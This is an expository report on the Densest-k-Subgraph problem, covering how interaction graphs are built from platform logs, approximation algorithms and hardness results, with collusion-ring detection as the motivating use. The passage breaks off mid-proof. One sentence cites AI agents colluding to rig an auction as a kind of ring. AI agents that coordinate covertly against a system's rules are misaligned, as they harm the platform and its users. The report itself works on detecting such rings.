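# Finding the densest k-member group in an interaction graph, and what its computational hardness means for detecting collusion rings

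## What is the search for the densest k-member group?

In graph theory and optimisation, the Densest-k-Subgraph problem (DkS) is to find the k nodes in a graph that have the most edges among themselves, for a given number k. A graph is a set of nodes with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. According to *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016), Kortsarz and Peleg first formulated the problem in the early 1990s, and researchers have worked on it since.

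*A Survey on the Densest Subgraph Problem and its Variants* (Lanciano, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2023) mentions several kinds of dense group, including communities in social networks, regulatory motifs in DNA, and sets of actors who coordinate a fraud in a transaction network. This report is about the fraud case. A collusion ring is a group of accounts or agents that secretly coordinate against the rules or interests of the system they are in, such as sellers who review one another's goods or AI agents that rig an auction. Members of a ring usually deal with one another, or do the same things at the same time, more than strangers would. A platform that records who interacts with whom can therefore look for a small group with unusually many internal links, and DkS is a natural way to define that search precisely.

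### From a log to a graph

A platform's log is a list of timestamped events, such as one account messaging or paying another, or two accounts voting for the same proposal. To search for a dense group, an analyst first turns these events into an interaction graph, whose nodes are the accounts or agents and whose edges, possibly weighted, record interactions between them. The analyst defines what "tightly coupled" means by choosing what counts as an edge, how much it weighs, and how close in time two actions must be to count as linked.

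Each message or payment gives an edge between its sender and receiver. Edges can also be inferred from shared targets. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) infers a link between two accounts when they retweet the same tweet, use the same hashtag or web address, mention the same account or join the same reply thread. Researchers often call a graph of inferred links a coordination network, but this report uses "interaction graph" for graphs with either kind of link. Inferred links are probably more useful for detecting a careful ring, because members who plan elsewhere don't need to message each other on the platform.

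Inferred links usually come from a graph that connects accounts to the items they touched. Projecting this graph onto the accounts adds an edge between any two that touched the same item, so an item shared by m accounts links all m of them to each other. If 500 people repost the same joke, the projection contains 124,750 edges among them, which makes them a perfectly dense group even if none of them colluded.

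Researchers have several remedies. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) weights an edge by the number of times both accounts shared the same items, and deletes every edge of weight 1 as a likely coincidence. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) discounts popular tweets, scores each pair of accounts by the similarity of their retweets, and keeps only the most suspicious 0.5% of edges. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) builds five pruned networks (from retweets, hashtags, web addresses, wording and images), then combines them into one unweighted network that links any pair with a strong tie in at least one of the five.

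Keeping or dropping the weights can change which group counts for more. Suppose that two enthusiasts repost 200 of the same posts, while every pair in a group of 20 accounts has just one shared post. The group has 190 pairs, so in a weighted graph its total weight is 190, less than the enthusiasts' 200. In an unweighted graph, the group has 190 edges and the enthusiasts have one.

Many accounts share the same link by chance, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short interval unless they coordinate. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes this rationale from earlier work. Most methods therefore connect two accounts only if they acted within the same time window. Suppose accounts A, B and C repost the same post at 12:00:05, 12:00:40 and 15:20. A one-minute window produces a single edge, between A and B, while a one-day window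 connects all three accounts in a triangle.

Studies don't agree on the time window for linking accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several published rules. One links accounts that posted an identical sequence of hashtags on the same day, another counts common reposts over seven days, and a third uses hashtags shared within five minutes. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) uses different time scales within one study, building one network from rapid retweets and another from similar texts posted within a year of each other.

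Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, measured how much the choice of time window matters. They took 14 datasets from verified information operations on social media, with the operation's accounts labelled, and built repost graphs with windows from ten seconds to one day. An edge connected two accounts that had reposted at least one common post within the window, and its weight was the number of distinct posts in common. They then split each graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, a standard clustering method. Louvain does not solve DkS, but it works on the same kind of graph, so the findings about windows apply to DkS too.

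With short windows, the communities in which labelled accounts formed a majority were often almost pure. In the Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria campaigns, such communities appeared in more than 80% of windows even when the windows were short. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, they hardly ever appeared. Panayiotou and colleagues computed purity only over windows that contained a majority community, so the purity figures make short windows look somewhat better than they are. Longer windows revealed slower coordination but also mixed in ordinary users who had reposted the same material. Letting consecutive windows overlap made little difference.

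They also found that a community can be pure without having heavy edges. In the Egypt and UAE campaign, the largest community at a one-minute window consisted almost entirely of labelled accounts for most of the campaign, but its members rarely had more than one repost in common within a window. A search for heavy edges could easily miss such a group.

### The problem, stated exactly

Suppose now that the graph is fixed. Write n for its number of nodes and, for any set S of nodes, write e(S) for the number of edges that have both ends in S. DkS is then the problem

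maximise e(S) subject to |S| = k.

In a weighted graph, e(S) is the total weight of those edges. Konar and Sidiropoulos (2021), in *Exploring the Subgraph Density-Size Trade-off via the Lovász Extension*, write the same problem with numbers in place of sets. Each node i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the node is in the group and 0 if not, and the task is to maximise xᵀWx subject to x₁ + … + xₙ = k, where W is the table of edge weights. (This expression counts every edge twice, which has no effect on which group wins.)

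Two measures describe how tightly a group holds together. Its density is e(S) divided by the number of pairs in the group, k(k − 1)/2, so it lies between 0 and 1. A group of density 1, in which every pair has an edge, is a clique. Its average degree is 2e(S)/k, the average number of fellow members each member is linked to. A large group can have a low density. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) describes groups of co-retweeting accounts that grew steadily as the time window widened from 15 minutes to a day, but many were stars, with one account at the centre and the rest linked only to it. A star of 20 accounts has 19 of a possible 190 edges, a density of 0.1.

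Manurangsi points out that when k is fixed, both measures are e(S) divided by a constant, so maximising either gives the same answer. When the size is free, maximising density is pointless, because any two linked accounts already have density 1. Lanciano and colleagues explain that the free-size version, usually called the Densest Subgraph Problem, therefore maximises e(S)/|S|, the number of edges per node, which is half the average degree. Fast exact algorithms for this version have existed since 1979, which raises the question of why one would fix k.

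The rest of this discussion uses the example of a platform with 10,000 accounts, 20 of which form a hidden ring (k = 20). Each pair of accounts inside the ring interacts with probability p = 0.5, and every other pair interacts with probability q = 0.01, all independently. The graph has about 500,000 edges on average, about 95 of which lie inside the ring.

| Group | Accounts | Edges inside | Density | Average degree |
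|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole platform | 10,000 | about 500,000 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| 20 accounts picked at random | 20 | about 2 | 0.01 | about 0.2 |
| The hidden ring | 20 | about 95 | 0.5 | about 9.5 |
| A clique of 20 | 20 | 190 | 1 | 19 |

The ring is much denser than the platform as a whole, but it has fewer than 5 edges per node, compared with 50 for the platform. Even a clique of 20 would have only 9.5. An algorithm that solved the free-size problem exactly would therefore return most of the platform and miss the ring. Fixing k at 20 excludes the large groups.

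Counting each account's contacts does not help much either. An ordinary account has about 100 links, with a standard deviation of about 10. A ring member has about 100 links to outsiders and 9 or 10 to other members, so its total is only about one standard deviation above average. Many innocent accounts have more links than that. The ring differs in where its members' links go.

The example is simpler than real life in at least two ways. First, real accounts differ widely in how active they are, and they form innocent clusters of friends and colleagues. Konar and Sidiropoulos note that real-world graphs are not known to follow models of this type. Second, an investigator rarely knows k in advance. One practical approach is to solve the problem for a range of sizes and see how the highest density changes with k, the trade-off that Konar and Sidiropoulos set out to explore.

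### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

The obvious method is to check every group of 20. The example has about 4 × 10⁶¹ such groups, so a machine that checked a billion billion per second would need roughly 10³⁶ years.

Some methods are faster than brute force, but probably none is fast on every graph. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of those for which they can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

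DkS is NP-hard because a fast, exact algorithm for it would also solve the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that all have edges to each other. Richard Karp's 1972 paper showed that the clique problem is among the hardest in NP, as the blog Computational Complexity (2005) recounts, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything else in NP. To solve the clique problem, the DkS algorithm would find the densest group of k nodes in the same graph. If that group has k(k − 1)/2 edges, it is a clique. If it has fewer, the graph contains no clique of that size, because no other group of k nodes has more edges. *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem* (2026) defines the k-clique problem this way, as checking whether the best DkS solution is a clique. In the example, the question is whether any 20 accounts have all 190 possible edges.

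Nobody has proved that this is impossible. That P is smaller than NP is still a conjecture, though one often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. According to a Taiwanese news report of 29 November, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), nobody had yet claimed to have settled the question, and OpenAI's refutation in October of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be, does not settle it.

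The search is probably hard even when rings are small. If k is always 20, checking every group takes time proportional to about n²⁰, which is polynomial but impractical with 10,000 accounts. It would help to have an algorithm in which a larger k multiplies the running time by some factor without raising the power of n. Lanciano and colleagues cite a proof by Cai that DkS is "W[1]-hard" in k, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

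DkS is also NP-hard on sparse graphs, even when no node has more than three edges. Sorge (2013), in *A More Complicated Hardness Proof for Finding Densest Subgraphs*, gives a deliberately longer proof of this known result. The hardness is a little surprising because the clique problem is easy on such graphs, where no clique can have more than four nodes.

This hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for DkS fails on some graphs, but a real platform's graph may not be one of them. A detector also doesn't need to find the very best group. An algorithm has approximation ratio r if, on every input, the group it returns has at least 1/r times as many edges as the best group of the same size. If the ring's 95 edges are the most that any 20 accounts have, an algorithm with ratio 2 must return a group of 20 with at least 48 edges. However, this doesn't guarantee that the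 algorithm identifies the ring's members, because a group can have 48 edges and contain none of them.

A detector must therefore find a small ring in a graph whose edges outnumber the ring's own by about 5,000 to one, and no known fast method finds the densest group in every case. How well it can still detect collusion depends on how close fast algorithms come to the best group and how much denser than the background a ring must be for any method to detect it. It also depends on whether real logs resemble the hard cases and whether a dense group is good evidence of collusion at all.

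## How close can a fast algorithm come to the densest group?

Fast algorithms can find the densest group exactly if it can be any size, and come within a factor of 2 of the highest density if it must have at least k members. If it must have exactly k members, the best known guarantee is a factor of about n^(1/4), or about 10 on a platform with n = 10,000 accounts.

### Groups of any size

The goal in the free-size problem is to find the group S with the most edges per node, e(S)/|S|. To see why this is easy, we can give each edge one unit of credit, split in any proportion between its two ends. A node's load is the total credit it receives. All the credit from edges inside S goes to members of S, so their loads add up to at least e(S). If the credit can be split so that every node's load is at most τ, then no group has more than τ edges per node.

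Andrew Goldberg's 1984 algorithm in effect tests a guess τ by looking for such a sharing. Suppose each edge at first gives half a unit of load to each of its ends, so that a node's load is half its degree. The algorithm then tries to move the surplus along edges from nodes with more than τ to nodes with less. This is a maximum-flow problem, in which the goal is to send as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacity. Fast exact algorithms exist for it. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (Grigorescu and Taziki, 2026) describes a compact version of the network, in which each edge can carry half a unit in either direction.

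The surplus left at the end equals the largest value of e(S) − τ|S| over all groups S, counting the empty group as zero. If no surplus is left, no group has more than τ edges per node. Otherwise, the bottleneck in the network is a group with more than τ edges per node, and the algorithm tries a higher τ. With 10,000 nodes, about 40 guesses at τ are enough to find exactly the group with the most edges per node.

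Moses Charikar's linear program reaches the same answer by another route. Each node v gets a number y_v and each edge uv a number x_uv, none of them negative, and the program is

maximise the sum of all x_uv, subject to x_uv ≤ y_u, x_uv ≤ y_v, and the sum of all y_v = 1.

To represent a group S, set y_v = 1/|S| for its members and x_uv = 1/|S| for the edges inside it. The total is then e(S)/|S|. Fractional solutions that match no group are also allowed, but they can't beat the best group. To see this, pick a threshold r between 0 and 1 and keep only the nodes with y_v ≥ r. Averaged over all r, the number of nodes kept is the sum of the y_v, which is 1. An edge survives as long as r is at most the smaller of y_u and y_v, so the average number of edges kept is at least the program's total. Some threshold must therefore give a group with at least that many edges per node. (The smaller of y_u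 and y_v is a simple case of the Lovász extension.)

Greedy peeling is much simpler than either. It deletes the node with the fewest edges, updates the other nodes' edge counts, and repeats until nothing remains. It then returns the graph that had the most edges per node at any stage. For example, if four accounts are all linked to each other, a fifth is linked to one of the four, and a sixth is linked only to the fifth, the six accounts have 8 edges, or 1.33 per node. Deleting the sixth account gives 7/5 = 1.4, and deleting the fifth gives 6/4 = 1.5. The next deletion leaves a triangle with 1 edge per node, so peeling returns the four accounts.

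Peeling always finds a group with at least half as many edges per node as the best group. Let S* be the best group, with λ edges per node. Every member of S* has at least λ links inside it, because deleting a member with fewer would raise the number of edges per node. Just before peeling deletes its first member of S*, all of S* is still present, so that member has at least λ links. Peeling always deletes the node with the fewest links, so every other remaining node also has at least λ. Adding up the links counts each edge twice, so the remaining graph has at least λ/2 edges per node, and peeling returns a group at least that dense.

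Peeling takes time proportional to the size of the graph. According to Grigorescu and Taziki, all earlier methods that came within an arbitrarily small fraction ε of the best answer were slower by at least a logarithmic factor. Their method runs in time proportional to (n + m)/ε³ · log(1/ε), where m is the number of edges, so it is also linear for a fixed ε. It uses a few rounds of flow to find nodes, most of them outside the densest group, deletes them, and then works more precisely on the remaining graph.

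This precision doesn't help find the ring in the running example, which has only 4.75 edges per node, while the platform as a whole has 50. An exact algorithm must return a group at least as dense as the whole platform. Since a group of s accounts can have at most (s − 1)/2 edges per node, that group must contain at least 101 accounts. Peeling guarantees at least half the maximum density, so it must return at least 51.

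The flow computation can maximise e(S) − τ|S| for any per-member penalty τ, but no choice of τ makes it return the ring. The ring's score is positive only when τ is below 4.75, and at any such τ the whole platform scores far higher. Above 4.75, the ring scores less than the empty set, which scores zero.

### At least k members

Requiring a minimum group size makes the problem harder, but not by much. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) recount in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that Andersen and Chellapilla introduced this version with an algorithm of ratio 3. Khuller and Saha, and independently Andersen, improved the ratio to 2. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, and if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio below 2.

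Grigorescu and Taziki come arbitrarily close to a factor of 2 in near-linear time. They use flow to pick out the nodes that matter most to the best group, and if there are fewer than k, they add arbitrary nodes to reach k. The nodes picked out by flow are connected densely enough that the padded group still has about half the optimal density.

But a minimum size rules out only groups that are too small, and an investigator looking for a ring needs to rule out groups that are too large. The platform has at least 20 members and far more edges per node than the ring, so it is still a much better answer to the at-least-k problem. *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the at-least-k optimum does limit how many edges any k nodes can have, to k times the optimum's edges per node. In the example, that limit is about 20 × 50 = 1,000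 edges, which is useless because 20 accounts form only 190 pairs.

The investigator needs a maximum size, and that version of the problem is roughly as hard as DkS itself. Manurangsi lists it among the problems for which a good approximation would yield a good one for DkS. Simply finding a large dense group and cutting it down does not solve the problem either. If a group has K members, k of them chosen at random keep only about (k/K)² of its edges, which comes to 2 edges for the whole platform and k = 20.

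### Exactly k members

Two simple methods have guarantees for groups of exactly k members. Peeling the graph until k nodes remain has a ratio of order n/k. In the example n/k is 500, which is too weak a guarantee to ensure even one edge. Peeling may do better in practice, since ring members have slightly more links than average and tend to be removed later. The other method is to return any connected group of k members, such as a star. It has at least k − 1 edges, and no group of k has more than k(k − 1)/2, so the ratio is at most k/2.

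Peeling has the better guarantee for large k and stars for small k. If we use whichever is better for each k, the guarantee is weakest when k is near √n, where both ratios are of order √n. Manurangsi traces the main steps in improving this worst case: Kortsarz and Peleg's first algorithm, an improvement by Feige, Kortsarz and Peleg that remained the best for almost a decade, a slightly better ratio from Goldstein and Langberg, and the current record from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

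| Algorithm | Ratio | Ratio at n = 10,000 | Edges promised if the best group has 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling or stars, whichever is better | n^0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Kortsarz and Peleg, 1993 | n^0.3885 | 36 | 3 |
| Feige, Kortsarz and Peleg, 2001 | about n^0.317 | 18.5 | 5 |
| Goldstein and Langberg, 2009 | n^0.3159 | 18.3 | 5 |
| Bhaskara and colleagues, 2010 | n^(0.25+ε) | 10 | 9 or 10 |

These ratios are for unweighted graphs. If the edges have weights, such as the number of posts that two accounts both shared, an algorithm can sort the edges into about log n classes of similar weight, solve the problem for each class and keep the best result. This worsens the ratio by a factor of about log n.

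### Log-density and counting trees

The 2010 algorithm compares the ring with the platform on a logarithmic scale. If a graph has N nodes and average degree N^α, its log-density is α. A clique has log-density of about 1, and a graph where everyone has a fixed number of links has log-density 0 however large it grows. In the running example, the platform has log-density 0.5 because its average degree is 100 = 10,000^0.5. The ring has log-density of about 0.75 because its average degree is 9.5, or about 20^0.75. Bhaskara and colleagues show that when a hidden group has a higher log-density than the graph around it, counting small trees can reveal that the group exists.

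The simplest useful tree for this example is a "claw", a centre linked to three leaves. For any three accounts chosen as leaves, the possible centres are the contacts all three share. In a random graph with n nodes and average degree D, three nodes share about D³/n² contacts, which is below 1 when D < n^(2/3). In a ring of k members who each have d links inside the ring, three members share about d³/k² contacts within it, which is above 1 when d > k^(2/3). Counting shared contacts therefore separates a ring with log-density above 2/3 from a background with log-density below 2/3.

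Three ordinary accounts in the example have 0.01 contacts in common on average, while three ring members have about 2. Across all 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples of accounts, chance alone should produce about 0.14 triples with five or more contacts in common, but an average of about 60 of the ring's 1,140 triples have that many. A search for such triples would therefore probably find the ring. It would have to check about 1.7 billion claws, which is feasible. On a real platform, it would also find groups of friends, who have many contacts in common without colluding.

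Each threshold r/s, where r and s are whole numbers, uses a different tree, with s edges and r + 1 leaves hanging from a central path. The claw is the tree for 2/3. The tree for 3/5 has two linked centres with two leaves each. A group of k nodes with d links each contains about kd^s copies of the tree, but there are at most k^(r+1) ways to choose the leaves, so an average choice belongs to about d^s/k^r copies. This is more than 1 when d > k^(r/s). In a random graph with a log-density below r/s, every choice of leaves belongs to only a few copies, at most a power of log n.

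Fixing the leaves matters because a hidden group need not be random. An algorithm could find a random group by looking for a small, dense pattern that is common in the group and absent elsewhere, but a dense group can be arranged to contain no copies of any particular pattern of that kind. A counting argument shows that any dense group still has many of these trees on some set of leaves.

Most graphs aren't random, so proving that the algorithm works on all graphs takes a further argument. The algorithm builds the tree one edge at a time and keeps a set of candidates for the current position on the central path. To extend the path, it replaces the candidates with all their neighbours. To attach a leaf, it chooses a node and keeps only the candidates linked to it. At each step it also searches for a dense group among the candidates and their neighbours. If every search failed, the densest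 group's share of the candidates would exceed 100% by the last step, so at least one search must succeed.

In a graph whose maximum degree is n^α, this method loses a factor of n^(α(1−α)). The exponent is largest at α = ½, where it is ¼, which gives the worst-case factor of n^(1/4). The factor is smaller for graphs with many fewer or many more links. At α = ¼, for example, it is n^(3/16), or about 5.6 for 10,000 nodes.

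The difficulty also depends on k, and is greatest when both k and the graph's average degree are near √n. In a random graph of that degree, a typical set of √n nodes has an average internal degree of about 1, and the densest such set's is not much higher. Tree counting detects a hidden group only when the group's average internal degree exceeds n^(1/4), so it misses groups below that threshold even if they are denser than any set of the same size in a random graph.

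The example platform already has the hardest average degree, so its hardest ring would have 100 members. If each pair of them interacted with probability 0.08, a member would have about 8 links to other members, compared with 1 in a random set of 100 accounts, yet the ring's log-density would be only 0.45. Bhaskara and colleagues tried several other techniques on random graphs, and none beat n^(1/4) in this hardest case. They got a ratio of n^(1/4−ε) by using clusters of nodes as leaves, but this takes 2^(n^(O(ε))) time, which is more than polynomial.

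### What the guarantee is worth

At n = 10,000 the ratio is 10, so if the best group of 20 has 95 edges, the theorem guarantees a group with about 10. Any connected group of 20 has at least 19 edges. Even if the ring were a clique with 190 edges, the theorem would guarantee only 19, the same number as in a star of 20 members.

The guarantee is informative only when members of the densest group average more than about 2n^(1/4) links to one another, because a connected group already has an average degree of nearly 2. On this platform, that means more than 20 links per member, so the ring needs at least 22 members. With a million accounts, the threshold rises to about 63 links.

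The algorithm's running time is n^(O(1/ε)), so a smaller ε improves the ratio but makes the algorithm slower. With ε = 0.1, the ratio at n = 10,000 grows from 10 to 25, and the running time could still be something like n¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰ steps.

The guarantee is therefore nearly useless for finding small rings. But its ratio is set by the worst possible graph, so it reveals little about how well the underlying idea works on other graphs. The random example is not a worst case, and counting claws would probably expose the ring there, even though the theorem guarantees fewer edges than a star has.

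The best known ratio, n^(1/4+ε), seems to have stood since 2010. Chen and colleagues called it the best known in 2025, and Manurangsi still described it as the state of the art in a revision dated October 2026. Recent progress has been on related problems. Chen and colleagues required the k nodes to be connected, and improved the ratio for weighted graphs from order n^(2/3) to order √n. Their algorithm guarantees this ratio even when its group is compared with the densest k-node group that need not be connected.

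A problem related to DkS asks for the fewest nodes that contain a given number of edges. It can be approximated within a factor of about n^0.17, as Chlamtáč (2026) notes in *An n^{0.3+ε}-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest*. At n = 10,000 this factor is 4.9, compared with 10 for DkS. But for the ring's 95 edges, it guarantees only a group of about 97 accounts, and any connected group of 96 accounts has at least 95 edges.

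### Cliques and very small groups

Better guarantees exist when the ring is a clique. In 1997, Feige and Seltser gave an algorithm that finds k nodes with density at least 1 − ε if the graph contains a clique of k nodes. Manurangsi gives its running time as n^(O(log n/ε)).

The algorithm guesses members one at a time. If every remaining node links to nearly all the others, the remaining graph is almost a clique, and the algorithm takes the nodes it needs from there. Otherwise it picks a node with many missing links and tries both excluding it from the clique and including it. If the node is excluded, the algorithm deletes it. If it is included, all the other members must be its neighbours, so the algorithm discards its non-neighbours, which make up at least a fraction ε of the remaining graph. This can happen only about (log n)/ε times.

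The algorithm takes less time for a looser approximation. It achieves a ratio of n^ε in time n^(O(1/ε)) by shrinking the graph by a factor of n^ε with each correct guess. For cliques, a polynomial-time algorithm can therefore achieve a ratio of n^ε for any fixed ε > 0, but no known polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio below n^(1/4) for general groups.

Guessing works even better on the example platform than this worst-case analysis suggests. If the 20 ring members formed a clique, any two of them would have the other 18 in common, plus about one outsider. Two ordinary accounts have only about one contact in common, so checking each of the 500,000 edges for a large overlap would find the clique. But the guarantee requires a link between every pair, so it doesn't cover the example's actual ring, where half the links are missing. Rings on real platforms could easily be missing links too,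 if the data covers only a short time window.

When k is very small, an algorithm can check every group. A platform with 10,000 accounts has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ groups of three and 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, which is feasible to check with enough machines. It has about 1.4 × 10²¹ groups of six, which is probably too many.

Matrix multiplication makes a faster search possible. To find a clique of six, we treat every linked pair of accounts as a single node in a new graph, and join two nodes if their four accounts are all linked to each other. A triangle in the new graph is a clique of six in the old one, and fast matrix multiplication finds triangles quickly. Finding a clique of k accounts this way takes about n^(ωk/3) steps when k is divisible by 3, where ω is the exponent in the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives the current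 bound as ω ≤ 9/4, a 2026 result from OpenAI, so the search takes about n^(0.75k) steps.

The same speed-up works for groups that are not cliques. A standard reduction turns the search for any fixed pattern of k nodes into a search for a clique, so an algorithm can search for each possible pattern (there are only 156 for six nodes) in turn, starting with the densest.

Many researchers had conjectured that n^(ωk/3) was essentially the best possible time for finding cliques, but Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted this in November 2026. Their algorithm takes n^((ω/3−c)k) steps for every sufficiently large fixed k, where c is a positive constant, as reported in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026). The exponent therefore still grows in proportion to k. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues,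 2026) makes a similar point about a related problem, in which the clique must take one node from each row of a k × k grid and the new algorithm improves only a constant in the exponent.

The matrix methods are also hard to use because they store enormous tables in memory. Jabal Ameli and colleagues give an algorithm for cliques of six that needs almost no memory, using a construction that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found. Their algorithm takes O(n^5.97) steps, compared with n⁶ for simple enumeration. At n = 10,000 that difference is a factor of 1.3, which constant factors could easily cancel.

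For a ring of 20, the matrix method would take roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, while brute force would check 4 × 10⁶¹ groups. The matrix method is therefore about 40 times faster, but both are far too slow to run in practice.

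## What has been proved about the hardness of the problem?

Finding the densest group of exactly k nodes is NP-hard, but nobody has proved that it is NP-hard to find a group of k nodes that is nearly as dense. Laekhanukit and colleagues noted in May 2026 that no such proof existed even for an approximation ratio of 1.001, and at the end of October Manurangsi still listed the question as open for every constant ratio. So P ≠ NP alone is not known to rule out a fast algorithm that always finds a group with at least 99.9% as many edges as the densest one. The evidence against such an algorithm depends on further hypotheses, and one of the most important turned out to be false in October 2026.

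The proof that the exact problem is hard doesn't extend to approximation because it depends on detecting a difference of a single edge. A clique of 20 accounts has 190 edges, but a graph without such a clique may have a group of 20 with 189. An algorithm with a ratio of 1.01 could return a group with 189 edges in both cases, so we couldn't tell from its answer which graph has the clique. To show that approximation is hard, a proof has to turn some hard problem into graphs where either some group of k nodes has many edges or every group of k nodes has far fewer. An algorithm whose ratio is smaller than the factor between these two edge counts would then solve the hard problem.

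### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hardness proofs usually start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. The formula has n variables, and each clause is a condition on at most three of them, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

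The best hardness result for DkS from a worst-case assumption used to rest on ETH. In 2017 Manurangsi proved that if ETH is true, no polynomial-time algorithm for DkS achieves a ratio of n^(1/(log log n)^c) on graphs with n nodes, where c is a constant. A stronger hypothesis, Gap-ETH, says that even telling satisfiable formulas from far-from-satisfiable ones takes exponential time. If Gap-ETH is true, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any ratio of the form n^(o(1)).

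Both hypotheses are false. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms for 3SAT in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm without human input on 16 October. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October, and the company announced the result on 26 October. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

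*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The saving over 2ⁿ grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c, which refutes ETH, but it stays above n^0.99 for all large n.

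The refutation removed the premise of the 2017 theorem without showing that its conclusion is false. Computational Complexity makes this point about ETH-based results in general. Still, some results now lack support in their original form. For instance, *Approximation Algorithms for Matroidal Prerequisite Systems* (July 2026) used the Gap-ETH bound for DkS to show that another optimisation problem is hard to approximate. Its reduction can probably start from Manurangsi's new theorem instead, but it would then rule out a smaller approximation ratio.

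Manurangsi posted a revision the day after OpenAI's announcement. It assumes only the Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis (Almost-ETH), according to which no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−γ)) time for any constant γ > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. If Almost-ETH is true, then for every constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between these two kinds of graph:

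- graphs that contain a clique of k nodes
- graphs in which every group of k nodes has density at most 2^(−(log n)^(1−ε)).

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), even on graphs that contain a k-clique. This ratio grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The 2017 theorem rules out a larger ratio but relies on a stronger assumption. For graphs with a k-clique, the theorem here can't be strengthened to a fixed power of n, because Feige and Seltser's algorithm achieves n^ε for every ε > 0.

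The theorem describes how the ratio must grow, and doesn't give a usable number for a particular platform. For 10,000 nodes and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 12.5, which is more than n^(1/4) = 10. This doesn't contradict the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues, because the theorem applies only in the limit of large graphs. For a million nodes, the formula gives 22, which is less than n^(1/4) = 32.

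### An older hypothesis under a new name

Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, proved that Almost-ETH is equivalent to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides whether a formula with clauses of any length is satisfiable in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, where L is the length of the formula. Several other researchers proposed Almost-ETH in the same week under the name Weak ETH.

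One direction of the proof is simple. Adding extra variables can break each long clause of a formula into short ones, which produces a 3SAT formula of proportional length. A 3SAT algorithm that violated Almost-ETH would therefore violate the Satisfiability Hypothesis too.

The other direction is harder because a 3SAT formula with n variables can have about n³ clauses. An algorithm that is fast relative to the formula's length may then be slow relative to n. Brunner and colleagues use a technique called sparsification, which replaces the formula with 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas that have only O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is a constant. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. Suppose that an algorithm ran in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time. Running it on every new formula would take

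2^(O(n^(1−δ) + n^((1+Cδ)(1−ε))))

steps in total. If δ is small enough, both powers of n are below 1, so the algorithm would violate Almost-ETH.

The equivalence makes the revised theorem somewhat more credible, since nobody has refuted the older hypothesis in 36 years. But this is weak reassurance, because ETH survived for 27 years and attracted far more attention before it failed. Brunner and colleagues list fallback hypotheses in case this one also fails. Other researchers have already adopted Almost-ETH, including in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (2026).

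### From a formula to a graph

Manurangsi's proof converts a 3SAT formula into a graph that has a large clique if the formula is satisfiable, and only sparse groups of that size if it isn't. In the rest of the proof, n is the number of variables in the formula and N is the number of nodes in the graph.

The formula itself first needs a gap, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates just one clause, which would make very little difference to the graph. Irit Dinur's version of the PCP theorem, a central result on approximation, creates this gap by turning a formula with m clauses into one that is longer by only a factor of some power of log m. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one; otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses. Each variable in the new formula also appears in at most d clauses, for a constant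 d.

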